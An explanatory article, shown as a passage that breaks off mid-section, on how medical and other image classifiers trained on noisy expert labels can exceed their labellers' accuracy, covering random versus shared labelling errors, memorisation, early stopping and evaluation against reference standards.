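# How image classifiers can outperform the experts who labelled their training data, and when to trust them

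## What it means for a classifier to beat its labellers

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories. One might sort photographs of moles into benign and malignant, another chest X-rays by whether they show pneumonia. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn rules from examples. Each example pairs an image with a label, the category the image supposedly belongs to. In medicine, the label usually records the opinion of a doctor who looked at the image. A person who supplies labels is a labeller, and label noise means differences between the labels and the truth.

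A network trained on doctors' opinions can become more accurate than the doctors, which at first seems to conflict with how training works.

### How a network learns from labels

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes to the blood vessels of the retina. The network uses millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn the pixels of a photograph of the back of the eye into a confidence between 0 and 1 for each grade of the disease. During training, the computer runs this calculation on an image with a grade on file, compares the result with that label, and shifts the parameters slightly to move the output towards the label. It repeats this with other images, in this case more than 1.6 million from 238,610 people.

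The network learns what a haemorrhage looks like without a programmer specifying it. It builds a representation, an internal numerical description of the image, and uses it to make a prediction. A cue is any property of the image that changes the prediction.

This procedure trains the network to match the labels without checking them against the truth, so a network that matched every label would repeat every mistake its labellers made. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that contradict the natural expectation that the quality of the training labels sets an upper limit on the network's accuracy.

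### Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and the reference standard

Researchers measure the accuracy of a classifier or a person against a reference standard, which is the set of answers they treat as true. In an imaginary group of nine patients, four have a disease according to the reference standard. The classifier gives each image a score, and a score above 0.5 counts as "diseased".

| Case | Reference standard | Classifier's score | Classifier's call |
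|---|---|---|---|
| A | diseased | 0.95 | diseased |
| B | diseased | 0.80 | diseased |
| C | diseased | 0.60 | diseased |
| D | diseased | 0.30 | healthy |
| E | healthy | 0.70 | diseased |
| F | healthy | 0.40 | healthy |
| G | healthy | 0.20 | healthy |
| H | healthy | 0.10 | healthy |
| I | healthy | 0.05 | healthy |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier calls diseased, here three out of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls healthy, here four out of five, or 80%. Both figures depend on the threshold. At 0.25 instead of 0.5, the classifier would also catch case D, raising sensitivity to 100%, but it would wrongly call case F diseased, lowering specificity to 60%. Krause and colleagues chose a very sensitive setting because, in screening, a missed case does more harm than an unnecessary referral.

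The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the diseased case has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Now suppose that the reference standard is wrong about case E, and that this patient has the disease. Measured against the truth, the same scores give a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 100% and an AUC of 0.95. The reference standard had counted a correct call as a mistake. This is the basic difficulty with testing any classifier that may be better than people. When people's opinions are the reference standard, every case in which the classifier is right and they are wrong counts against it.

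Researchers therefore keep training labels separate from test labels, and often spend far more effort on each test label. Guan and colleagues drew their training labels from a pool of 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees, and many of the 126,522 training images had grades from only a few of them. Three retina specialists graded each of the 3,547 test images and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus, a procedure called adjudication. The team also removed from the training data all grades by doctors who had graded test images, because the network might otherwise have scored well by learning those doctors' grading habits.

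Even a careful consensus can be just another reading of the same image. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review of software for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth, points out that a study can use such a consensus as its reference standard and still satisfy the usual reporting guidelines. One label it discusses had a sensitivity of only 0.27 when checked against tissue under a microscope.

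### How far experts disagree

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, the stage at which new blood vessels grow. In the data that Guan and colleagues used, two experts grading the same image agreed 55.4% of the time. An expert who graded the same image again later repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time.

These figures imply a minimum error rate. If each image has a single right grade, at least one expert is wrong whenever two disagree. Since they disagree on 44.6% of images, their average error rate is at least 22.3%. The same reasoning applied to one expert's two readings gives at least 14.7%. The real error rates may be higher, since two readings can agree on a wrong grade.

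Other groups have found similar disagreement. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (2022), three graders agreed unanimously on 56% of images, split two to one on 39%, and gave three different grades to the remaining 5%. *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts* (2025) tested 15 optometrists and 8 ophthalmologists, whose grades matched those in the dataset 64.8% of the time. The match rate was lowest for moderate retinopathy, at 37.5%.

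Some of this disagreement is about where to draw the line between neighbouring grades. When the 2025 study reduced the question to whether the patient needed a referral, the match rose to 86.3%. Graders also agree more after practising together. *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* (2025) reports very high agreement between paired graders after eight consensus meetings (a kappa of 91%, where kappa discounts agreement by luck). The 55.4% figure therefore describes doctors who work separately on a fine-grained scale, which is how most large sets of training labels are made.

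Labellers' mistakes can be random or shared. A random error, such as a slip caused by inattention or tiredness, does not depend on what is in the image, and other labellers do not share it. A shared error is one that different labellers make on the same kind of image. We can learn a good deal about random errors from disagreement figures, but very little about shared ones, because labellers who all make the same mistake agree with each other.

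### Three claims that people run together

"Better than the experts" can mean different things. The most modest claim is that a classifier beats the average individual labeller. A harder test is to beat a panel whose members vote or confer. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) distinguish the accuracy of a randomly chosen labeller, the pooled label of all the labellers, and the true label, which may be impossible to obtain. They criticise researchers for often mistaking agreement with the pooled label for accuracy against the true label.

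The gap between an individual and a panel can be large. The three retina specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues, working alone, had sensitivities between 74.4% and 82.1% for moderate or worse retinopathy. A simple majority vote of the same three reached 88.1%. A classifier with a sensitivity of 85% and the same specificity would therefore beat every one of them and lose to their vote. (The comparison flatters the specialists somewhat, as the reference standard was the consensus that these same three people later reached.)

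Another standard is the best individual labeller, who is harder to beat than the average labeller but easier to beat than the panel. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess game transcripts and found that it could sometimes outplay every player in the data.

The third claim is that a classifier uses information in the image that no person can see, or at least that no expert has learned to read. Accuracy figures alone cannot establish this, because it is a claim about which cues the classifier uses. A classifier might outscore a whole panel using only familiar signs, by weighing them more consistently than people do. Another might pick up a cue unknown to any doctor and still be worse than doctors overall, because it misses much of what they notice.

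### Meehl and Goldberg

The idea that a formula might outdo an expert is much older than neural networks. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared forecasts by clinicians with forecasts from simple equations or tables. According to the passages in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, he found the statistical forecasts about as good as the clinicians' or better.

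One of these studies compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors had both numbers, further test results, an eight-page personal record and an interview. The equation's predictions correlated .45 with the men's grades and .70 with the women's, compared with .35 and .69 for the counsellors' predictions.

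Meehl cautioned that the studies gave little information about the clinicians' skill, that some tested an equation on the same people whose data had been used to set its weights, and that nearly all concerned success in training, relapse into crime or recovery from psychosis. The finding still held in a much larger set of studies. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report on 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the clinician. In most of them the clinician had more information than the formula.

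Researchers had fitted many of these formulas to actual outcomes, an advantage that a network trained on opinions lacks. Goldberg (1970) removed that advantage in *Man versus Model of Man*. The data came from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis and a profile of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted that person's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the equations' predictions with the diagnoses.

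The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical equation's correlated .31. For 86% of the psychologists, the equation fitted to their ratings was more accurate than they were. This advantage largely held up on new cases. When Goldberg fitted each equation to a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the other nine tenths, the equation was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

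Goldberg explained the result with a formula that splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re measures how well the best linear equation could predict the diagnoses from the 11 scores. G measures how closely the judge's own weighting of the scores resembles that best weighting. Rs measures how consistently the judge applies their own weighting from case to case. C captures any valid insight that a linear equation misses, such as an informative combination of scores. The equation that imitates the judge has an accuracy of G × Re. It gains accuracy over the judge by applying the judge's weighting consistently, but loses some by leaving out anything else the judge knew.

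For the typical psychologist, G was .68, Re .46, Rs .77 and C .08. Perfect consistency raised the first part of the sum from about .24 to .31, while losing the second part subtracted about .05. The equation was slightly more accurate than the psychologists because their extra insight added less accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

Goldberg's equations used no information that the psychologists lacked, and they beat the average individual psychologist but not the panel. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated .35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical equation, and an equation fitted to that average reached only .33. Averaging the ratings had already removed most of the inconsistency, so an equation had little left to remove.

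The effect is real but small, at least for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 52 judgement tasks, and the equation did better than the judge in 42 of them. The average gain in correlation was .07, but for expert judges it was .03, with a margin of error that included zero.

Consistency, rather than distilled expertise, may explain much of what Goldberg found. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, combined ratings of 847 candidates for management jobs using random weights, which were the same for every candidate. These formulas reliably predicted later job performance better than the expert assessors' overall judgements did. The weights were all positive, so the formulas had the direction of each rating right, but they contained no other expertise. A trained network is also consistent, giving the same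 image the same score every time, whereas the eye specialists repeated their own grades on 70.7% of images.

### Routes to better-than-labeller accuracy

Consistency does not correct errors that the judges share. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about what a piece of information is worth, a model of their judgements will reproduce them. Shared errors therefore need a different remedy from random ones.

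Training can average out random labelling errors. A network fits one set of parameters to many thousands of images, and errors that follow no pattern in the images do not push those parameters in a consistent direction.

A classifier with a good representation may avoid some of the errors its labellers share. Suppose labellers recognise a disease when its signs are plain but tend to miss it when the signs are faint. If the network's representation places the faint cases close to the plain ones, it can label both correctly. Whether that happens depends on the images and on how the network learned its representation.

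*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list for language models. Its "skill denoising" averages out independent mistakes, and its "skill generalization" uses a shared underlying structure to answer questions that no single expert could. It adds "skill selection", which works when experts mostly speak about what they know best. In image labelling, that would require each doctor to label mainly the kinds of case they read well.

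All of these start from expert opinion. The remaining route instead uses outcome labels, which come from a biopsy, a laboratory test or what later happened to the patient. A network trained on outcomes isn't trained to imitate a labeller's reading of the image, and it has the clearest chance of learning a cue that no labeller knew about.

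## How training averages out random labelling errors

Suppose a doctor sorts a large set of images into diseased and healthy, and a fifth of the labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the images, such as lapses of attention. A network trained on these labels can still classify far more than 80% of images correctly. When training adjusts the parameters to fit one image's label, the output for similar images changes too. Among many similar images, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, so their combined effect moves the output towards the correct answer.

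### Why random flips leave the decision unchanged

Take a group of images that look alike, and let p be the share of them that come from patients with the disease. (It need not be 0 or 1, because an image may not settle the diagnosis.) The labeller reverses the correct label with probability r, whatever the image shows. A positive label can then arise in two ways: the patient has the disease and the labeller is right, or the patient is healthy and the labeller is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

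probability of a positive label = (1 − r) × p + r × (1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r) × p

If r is 0.2 and 90% of the group have the disease, 74% of the images get a positive label.

During training, each positive label raises the network's output for the group slightly, and each negative label lowers it. With the usual training penalty, these changes balance when the output equals the share of positive labels, so the output settles near 0.74 instead of 0.90. That confidence is too low, but it is still above 0.5, so the decision is correct.

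The same holds for every other group. When p is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 for any r. When r is below 0.5, the result increases with p, so it is on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability. When r is 0.5, the labels are as random as coin tosses and every group gets 0.5. When r is above 0.5, the decisions reverse.

If the diagnosis could always be determined from the image, so that p was always 0 or 1, a network that learned these shares exactly would make no mistakes, even though its labeller would still be wrong on one image in five.

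Real labellers make more errors on some images than on others. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that such errors also leave the decision at 0.5 unchanged, provided that each image's error rate is below one half and is the same in both directions. Other cut-offs need adjusting. For example, a screening programme might want to refer everyone with at least a 10% chance of disease. If r is 0.2 for all images, the formula turns 10% into 0.26, and the programme can use 0.26 as its cut-off. If r varies between images, so does the correct cut-off, and nobody can set it without knowing each image's error rate.

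### Labellers who miss disease but never over-call it

Labellers can also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose they miss 30% of diseased cases at random and never call a healthy case diseased. If the probability that a case is diseased is p, the probability that it is labelled positive is then 0.7 × p.

| True probability of disease | Probability of a positive label, 20% random flips | Probability of a positive label, 30% of disease missed |
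|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

A network that calls a case diseased when its output passes 0.5 now requires a true probability above 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, so it wrongly dismisses every group whose true probability is between 0.50 and 0.71. The ranking of cases does not change, because 0.7 × p still rises with p, and the AUC depends only on the ranking. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 restores the original decisions. To calculate this cut-off, a team needs to estimate what fraction of diseased cases its labellers miss, which it could do with a small set of carefully checked images.

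More generally, the classifier with the best AUC on the faulty labels also has the best AUC on the correct ones, as long as errors are random within the diseased cases and within the healthy cases. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits this result to a 2015 paper by Menon and others. Menon and colleagues extended it in a 2016 paper to labellers who make most of their mistakes on images whose true probability of disease is near one half, which they consider a reasonable model of human labelling. The guarantee fails if labellers often label as healthy a kind of image that nearly always means disease.

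### Handwritten digits with mostly wrong labels

Guan and colleagues tested how much random labelling error a network can tolerate, using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits with known true labels. They replaced a fraction of the labels with other digits chosen at random, then trained a small network on 50,000 of the images. Because they replaced the labels only once, before training, each image kept the same label throughout, and the network could average out errors only across images.

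Trained on correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of the test images. The error rate rose to only 2.29% when half the training labels were wrong, and to 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

The last figure is possible because the correct label is still more than twice as common as any other. Among images of a 7, 20% are labelled 7, and the other 80% of the labels are spread over nine digits, at about 8.9% each. A network that reports its highest-scoring digit will therefore usually be right. The correct digit loses its lead only when 90% of the labels are wrong, which makes all ten digits equally common. Guan and colleagues found that the error rose catastrophically once the labels became extremely unreliable.

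This tolerance depends on wrong labels being scattered. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained networks on digits with 40% of the labels wrong. When they scattered the wrong labels evenly, a network that had seen each image once gave 0.8% of the mislabelled training images their wrong label. When the wrong label was always the next digit up, so that a mislabelled 3 became a 4, it did so for 21%. The network also misread correctly labelled images as the next digit up about as often, so it had learned a false pattern rather than memorised individual labels.

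Grades of retinopathy probably resemble the second case more than the first. A doctor who misgrades a moderate case is more likely to choose mild or severe than any other grade. With five grades and errors spread evenly across the other four, the correct grade would remain the most common label until 80% of the labels were wrong. If all the errors fall on one neighbouring grade, that threshold drops to 50%.

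### How many noisy labels equal one correct label

The digit experiment had tens of thousands of images. To estimate how much that mattered, Guan and colleagues calculated the mutual information between label and truth, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the true digit. With ten equally likely digits, the initial uncertainty is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (units of information), and a correct label removes all of it.

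For a noisy label, one considers every combination of true digit and label. If the two were unrelated, each combination would have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With 80% of the labels wrong, the actual probabilities are

- 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for each of the 10 combinations in which label and truth match;
- 0.1 × 0.8 / 9 ≈ 0.0089 for each of the 90 combinations in which they differ.

The mutual information is the sum, over all the combinations, of the actual probability times the logarithm of its ratio to 0.01:

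10 × 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.01) + 90 × 0.0089 × ln(0.0089 / 0.01) ≈ 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044

Each noisy label therefore carries about a fiftieth of the information in a correct one, and 60,000 of them carry as much information as 60,000 × 0.044 / 2.3, or about 1,148, correct labels. In practice, the team needed about 1,000 correct labels to get similar results, so the network was using nearly all the information in the noisy labels.

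The same calculation shows how much random errors reduce the value of a label in a yes-or-no diagnosis where both answers are equally common. At an error rate of 20%, a label is worth 0.28 of a correct one. At 40%, it is worth only 0.03, so a network would learn about as much from 2,000 images as from 60 correctly labelled ones. In theory, training can average out random errors at any rate below one half, but when the rate is close to one half, many medical projects may not have enough data.

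Kaplun, Malach and colleagues prove in *Knowledge Distillation* (2022) that the number of images sufficient for a given accuracy grows with 1/γ², where γ is the gap between the probability of the right label and that of the most probable wrong label. Raising the share of randomly flipped labels from 20% to 40% shrinks the gap from 0.6 to 0.2, which multiplies the sufficient number of images by nine. Their guarantee is useful only for classifiers that are simple relative to the amount of training data. Large networks often have more parameters than training images and can fit each label separately instead of averaging out the errors.

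### Networks that memorise wrong labels

Baygorrea and Gomes followed this process in a network with 669,706 parameters. They trained it for 200 passes through a set of 60,000 digits and measured its accuracy on new images after each pass.

| Training labels that were wrong | Best accuracy on new images | Accuracy after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
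| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

When some training labels were wrong, the network performed best, on average, between the third and sixth passes through the data. After five passes with 20% of the labels wrong, it assigned the true digit to 96.3% of the mislabelled training images. It began to fit the wrong labels around the tenth pass, and by the end of training it reproduced 96% to 98% of them.

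By then its accuracy on new images had fallen close to the share of correct training labels, at least when most labels were wrong. Accuracy was 43.0% with 40% of labels correct, and 20.0% with 20% correct. A network that memorises in this way makes errors about as often as its labellers, so it loses its advantage over them.

Kaplun and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a larger network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. When 20% of the cats in the training set were labelled "dog", the fully trained network misclassified up to 20% of new cats as dogs. Training had not averaged out the wrong labels within each network, but each one misclassified a different selection of cats, so a vote among ten such networks almost eliminated the error.

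### Early stopping and regularisation

The simplest defence against memorisation is early stopping, in which a team checks the network on held-out images during training and keeps the version that did best. The held-out labels can be as noisy as the training labels. If a network's true accuracy is a and the labels flip at random with rate r, its agreement with the labels is r + (1 − 2r) × a, which is highest when a is highest. Guan and colleagues chose their stopping point using 7,804 retinal images graded by the ordinary pool of doctors, without adjudication.

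They combined this with regularisation techniques, which make it harder for a network to fit individual images. They penalised large parameters and overconfident outputs, and switched off random parts of the network during training (dropout). They also started from a network already trained to recognise everyday objects.

Early stopping may matter less for large networks than the digit experiments suggest. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, but 20% of the 7,000 training images were cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small and shallow networks got worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they memorised the cars, while larger and deeper ones reached their best accuracy only after fitting every random label. The pattern held under several training methods, and when the random labels were on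 cats and dogs instead of cars.

This is consistent with the result about mislabelled cats. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared each network with its own earlier stages, and a network can perform best at the end of training yet still perform worse than one trained on correct labels. The errors in their random labels also went in both directions, whereas in the other experiment the wrong label depended on the category, so mislabelled cats were labelled as dogs.

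Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also mathematically analysed a simpler type of classifier, which judges the similarity of images by a fixed formula. Whether it benefits from early stopping depends on the share of random labels and on how the formula divides its capacity between the general rule and individual exceptions, but not on the number of training images. For one such formula, training to the end was best when fewer than about 26% of the labels were random. Above that level, stopping early helped by tenths of a percentage point, and a well-chosen penalty on complexity helped more. The researchers don't yet know why large networks behave like the favourable cases.

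Networks also don't always learn general patterns before they memorise. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on arithmetic problems or handwritten digits fitted wrong labels earlier than correct ones when each update to the parameters used the entire training set instead of a small batch of examples.

Real labelling errors can affect training differently from random ones. In *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, Jiang and Yang (2020) describe a Google experiment that used pictures found by searching the web for a category's name. Three to five people checked each picture, so the team could build training sets with known shares of wrong labels. When 60% of the labels were wrong, a network trained to recognise car models reached an accuracy of 0.66 with web mistakes and only 0.09 with random ones. The web mistakes were milder, since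 a picture wrongly labelled "ladybug" often showed another insect. But with web mistakes the networks did not clearly learn patterns first, and Jiang and Yang warn that early stopping may not work on such data. Starting from a network already trained on clean images did help.

For medical labels, neither early stopping nor training to the end is a safe default. A team can compare the two on held-out images, but if the held-out labels contain the same non-random mistakes as the training labels, a network that repeats those mistakes will score better.

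### Learning from each doctor separately

When several people label the same images, a team can average their labels before training. Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, had ten pathology experts mark dividing cells in images of dog tumours. Classifiers trained on one expert's labels had an average accuracy of 0.84, ranging from 0.74 to 0.87 depending on the expert. Combining labels from two or more experts raised the average to 0.87 and the minimum to 0.85. Giving more weight to cells that several experts had marked raised the average to 0.88.

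An average discards the information about who gave which label. If a strict doctor calls an image moderate and a lenient one calls it mild, the difference may reflect the doctors' habits rather than anything in the image. Guan and colleagues therefore built a network that predicts each doctor's grade separately. It has a shared body, which turns the photograph into a representation, and 31 output layers. Thirty of these correspond to doctors who had each graded at least 1,000 images, and the last represents all the other doctors together. During training, an image affects only the output layers of the doctors who graded it. For a new image, the network predicts all 31 grades and averages them.

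In a second stage, the team froze the rest of the network and learned how much weight to give each simulated doctor in that average. For each training image, they took the simulated doctors whose real counterparts had *not* graded it and adjusted their weights to bring their combined prediction closer to the grades from the real doctors who had. A simulated doctor gets more weight if it predicts other doctors' grades well, and also if its mistakes differ from those of the other simulated doctors, because such mistakes tend to cancel in the average.

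The team measured errors on the five-step scale against the adjudicated grades of the test images, averaging over ten training runs.

| Method | Five-class error |
|---|---|
| One network trained on the doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| Same network, with labels first corrected by estimates of each doctor's reliability | 23.74% |
| 31 simulated doctors, equal weights | 21.86% |
| 31 simulated doctors, learned weights | 20.58% |

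Learning from the doctors separately thus removed about a seventh of the errors. On the simpler question of whether a patient had moderate or worse retinopathy, the error fell from 9.92% to 9.07%. More detailed labels also helped. Even for this yes-or-no question, a network trained on all five grades had an AUC of 97.11%, compared with 95.58% for one trained on yes-or-no labels. This fits the information calculation, since a grade on a five-step scale carries more information than a yes or no.

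None of the doctors graded the test images, so the paper does not report their error rate on them. The experiment therefore shows that one way of using the doctors' labels is better than another, but not that the network was better than the doctors. Only the paper's other experiment, with digits, shows a network outperforming the labels it was trained on.

The doctors' 55.4% agreement implies an average error of at least 22.3% on the images where the team measured it, while the best network's error was 20.58%. This is an indirect hint that the network was more accurate, but the test images may have been easier or had a different mix of grades, which could easily account for a few percentage points. A proper comparison would have the same doctors grade the 3,547 test images and would score their grades against the same adjudicated standard as the network's.

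### General conditions for beating the experts

Zhang and colleagues use the term "transcendence" for a model that scores higher than the best individual expert in its training data. In their mathematical setting, a randomly chosen expert answers each question, and the model learns the average of the experts' answer probabilities. If the model then draws its answers at random from those probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert. It can beat the best expert only if it favours the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote. An image classifier that reports its highest-scoring category already does this. The memorising networks that repeated their labellers' error rate behaved more like the random draw.

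The vote helps if the experts' errors are independent, and even one expert is enough if the mistakes are random. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, training separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. When the models nearly always chose their most probable move, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third did not surpass its players. The team suggests that the stronger players' moves were less varied, so there were fewer individual blunders to average out. Random mistakes may account for the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not for the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. The team cautions that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

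Abreu and colleagues found the same effect in language models that learned invented facts from simulated experts. When 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right and made different errors, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

They also studied a case where non-experts share misconceptions, so a plain vote would fail. Skill selection can still make a model better than every expert, as long as each expert writes mostly about familiar topics. Suppose two doctors with different specialities label two kinds of image. Each is right on 80% of the images in their own speciality and 10% of the others. If each doctor labels half the images of each kind, 45% of the labels for either kind are correct, and a network will learn the wrong answer. If each instead labels 80% of the images in their own speciality and 20% of the others, 66% of the labels are correct, and the network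 can learn the right answer for both kinds.

Neither paper tests image classifiers on labels from real experts. Zhang and colleagues mainly study chess, with smaller tests on question answering and an artificial classification task, and Abreu and colleagues study text. Skill selection may be rare in medical imaging, where projects often assign images without regard to who reads them best. Guan and colleagues tried to exploit differences in expertise by letting the weights of their simulated doctors vary from image to image. The error was 20.63%, no better than with fixed weights, though they expect this approach would help more if the doctors' abilities differed more.

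## When labellers share the same mistakes

Random errors average out because, for each kind of image, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. If most labellers misread one kind of image in the same way, most of its labels are wrong, and averaging them gives the wrong label.

In an imaginary set of scans, four fifths of the tumours are plain and one fifth are faint. Each doctor spots 80% of the plain tumours but only 30% of the faint ones. Several doctors read each scan independently, and a majority vote decides its label.

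| Doctors voting | Plain tumours labelled correctly | Faint tumours labelled correctly | All tumours labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 76% |
| 9 | 98% | 10% | 80% |

Adding more votes raises the overall figure but lowers the figure for faint tumours. A team that checked only the overall figure, in the last column, would conclude that its labels were getting better.

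Collecting more images does not help either. If each scan gets a single label, a network's output for faint tumours settles near 0.30, the share of positive labels, which counts as healthy at the usual cut-off of 0.5. Positive labels would outnumber negative ones by luck about 5% of the time with ten faint tumours in the training data, but practically never with a thousand.

These labels still contain some information. If the doctors label only 5% of healthy scans as tumours, a classifier that outputs 0.30 for a faint tumour still ranks it above a healthy scan, and a lower cut-off would catch it. But if every doctor misses faint tumours every time, those scans get the same labels as healthy ones, and no cut-off can separate the two.

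*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), a study of medical images labelled by AI models, summarises the theory similarly: unless someone corrects for the error rates, labelling errors that depend on the category or the image leave a bias that more data cannot remove.

### Random and look-alike errors on medical images

Researchers usually compare types of error by starting with correct labels and making some of them wrong. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, did this with about 90,000 images of colon tissue in nine categories. For random errors, they replaced labels with other categories picked at random. For look-alike errors, they trained a network on correct labels and chose wrong categories that were plausible according to its predictions.

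Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, ran a similar comparison on eight types of blood cell and eight types of skin lesion. Their look-alike errors followed confusions that people make, such as labelling a melanoma as an ordinary mole. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across categories so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Images | Share of labels that were wrong | Accuracy with random errors | Accuracy with look-alike errors |
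|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue (Ma and colleagues) | 20% | 94.4% | 93.3% |
| Colon tissue (Ma and colleagues) | 50% | 93.8% | 76.6% |
| Blood cells (Li and Wang) | 40% | 89.4% | 82.3% |
| Skin lesions (Li and Wang) | 40% | 45.4% | 53.6% |

None of these networks had special protection against wrong labels during training. On colon tissue, it hardly mattered whether the errors were random or between look-alike tissues when a fifth of the labels were wrong, but it mattered a great deal when half were. As with the handwritten digits, random errors are spread over all the wrong categories, whereas look-alike errors can be concentrated in one or two similar tissues, leaving the correct label only slightly more common than a wrong one.

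The colon figures come from the point in training when accuracy was highest. By the end, the networks trained on 50% wrong labels had memorised many of them, and their accuracy had fallen to between 52% and 57% for both types of error. Special training methods helped, and the best one, which treats images with suspicious labels as unlabelled, reached 92.3% with 50% look-alike errors.

The skin images show the opposite order, probably because the categories differ so much in size. Ordinary moles make up about half of the 25,331 images, while one rare type, dermatofibroma, has only 239. Relabelling 40% of the moles at random would add more than 700 of them to each other category, enough to outnumber the correctly labelled images in the rarest ones. Look-alike errors spread mislabelled images across fewer categories.

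Methods that search for wrong labels can also mistake rare diseases for errors. One method that Li and Wang tested, Co-Teaching, trains on the images whose labels the network fits most easily and ignores the rest. With 40% look-alike errors on the skin images, it classified 68% of all images correctly but didn't recognise any cases of three rare types, including squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer that needs treatment.

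Other studies have found that the type of labelling error makes little difference. In *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (2023), a team trained networks on 1,000 chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, after changing 5% to 25% of the labels. Some networks learned from labels with errors in both directions, and others from labels with only false alarms or only missed cases. The AUC fell at about the same rate for all three types of error. But the team chose the X-rays to mislabel at random, so even the one-sided errors had no link to what was in the image. The team also warns that a bias shared by all readers would be nearly impossible to correct.

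In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) studied networks that trace the outline of the heart in ultrasound images. A standard network performed well despite random errors in its training labels, and despite systematic ones up to a level of 50%.

The classification experiments all leave out the hardest case, where labellers get most images of a recognisable kind wrong, as doctors do when they overlook faint tumours. Even for look-alike errors, the researchers chose at random which images of a category to mislabel, so an image with a wrong label usually had very similar images with correct ones. When most images of a kind are mislabelled, a network can avoid the mistake only by learning from images of a different kind.

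### How neighbouring images can correct a label

A network classifies an image by its position in the representation. Suppose the representation places each faint tumour close to several obvious tumours with correct labels. To reproduce the doctors' mistake, the network would have to draw a boundary that separates each faint tumour from its neighbours. If the network cannot draw such an intricate boundary, it has to give them all the same label. Calling them all diseased contradicts far fewer labels than calling them all healthy, so training favours the correct answer even for the images whose labels are wrong.

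Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a theorem. They call the source of the labels the teacher and the model trained on them the student. The teacher's errors need not be random, and it can make the same mistake on the same kind of image every time. The theorem deals with one true category at a time, such as all images of tumours, and uses these quantities:

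- α is the share of these images that the teacher labels wrongly. It must be below one half.
- d is the share on which the student's answer differs from the teacher's label.
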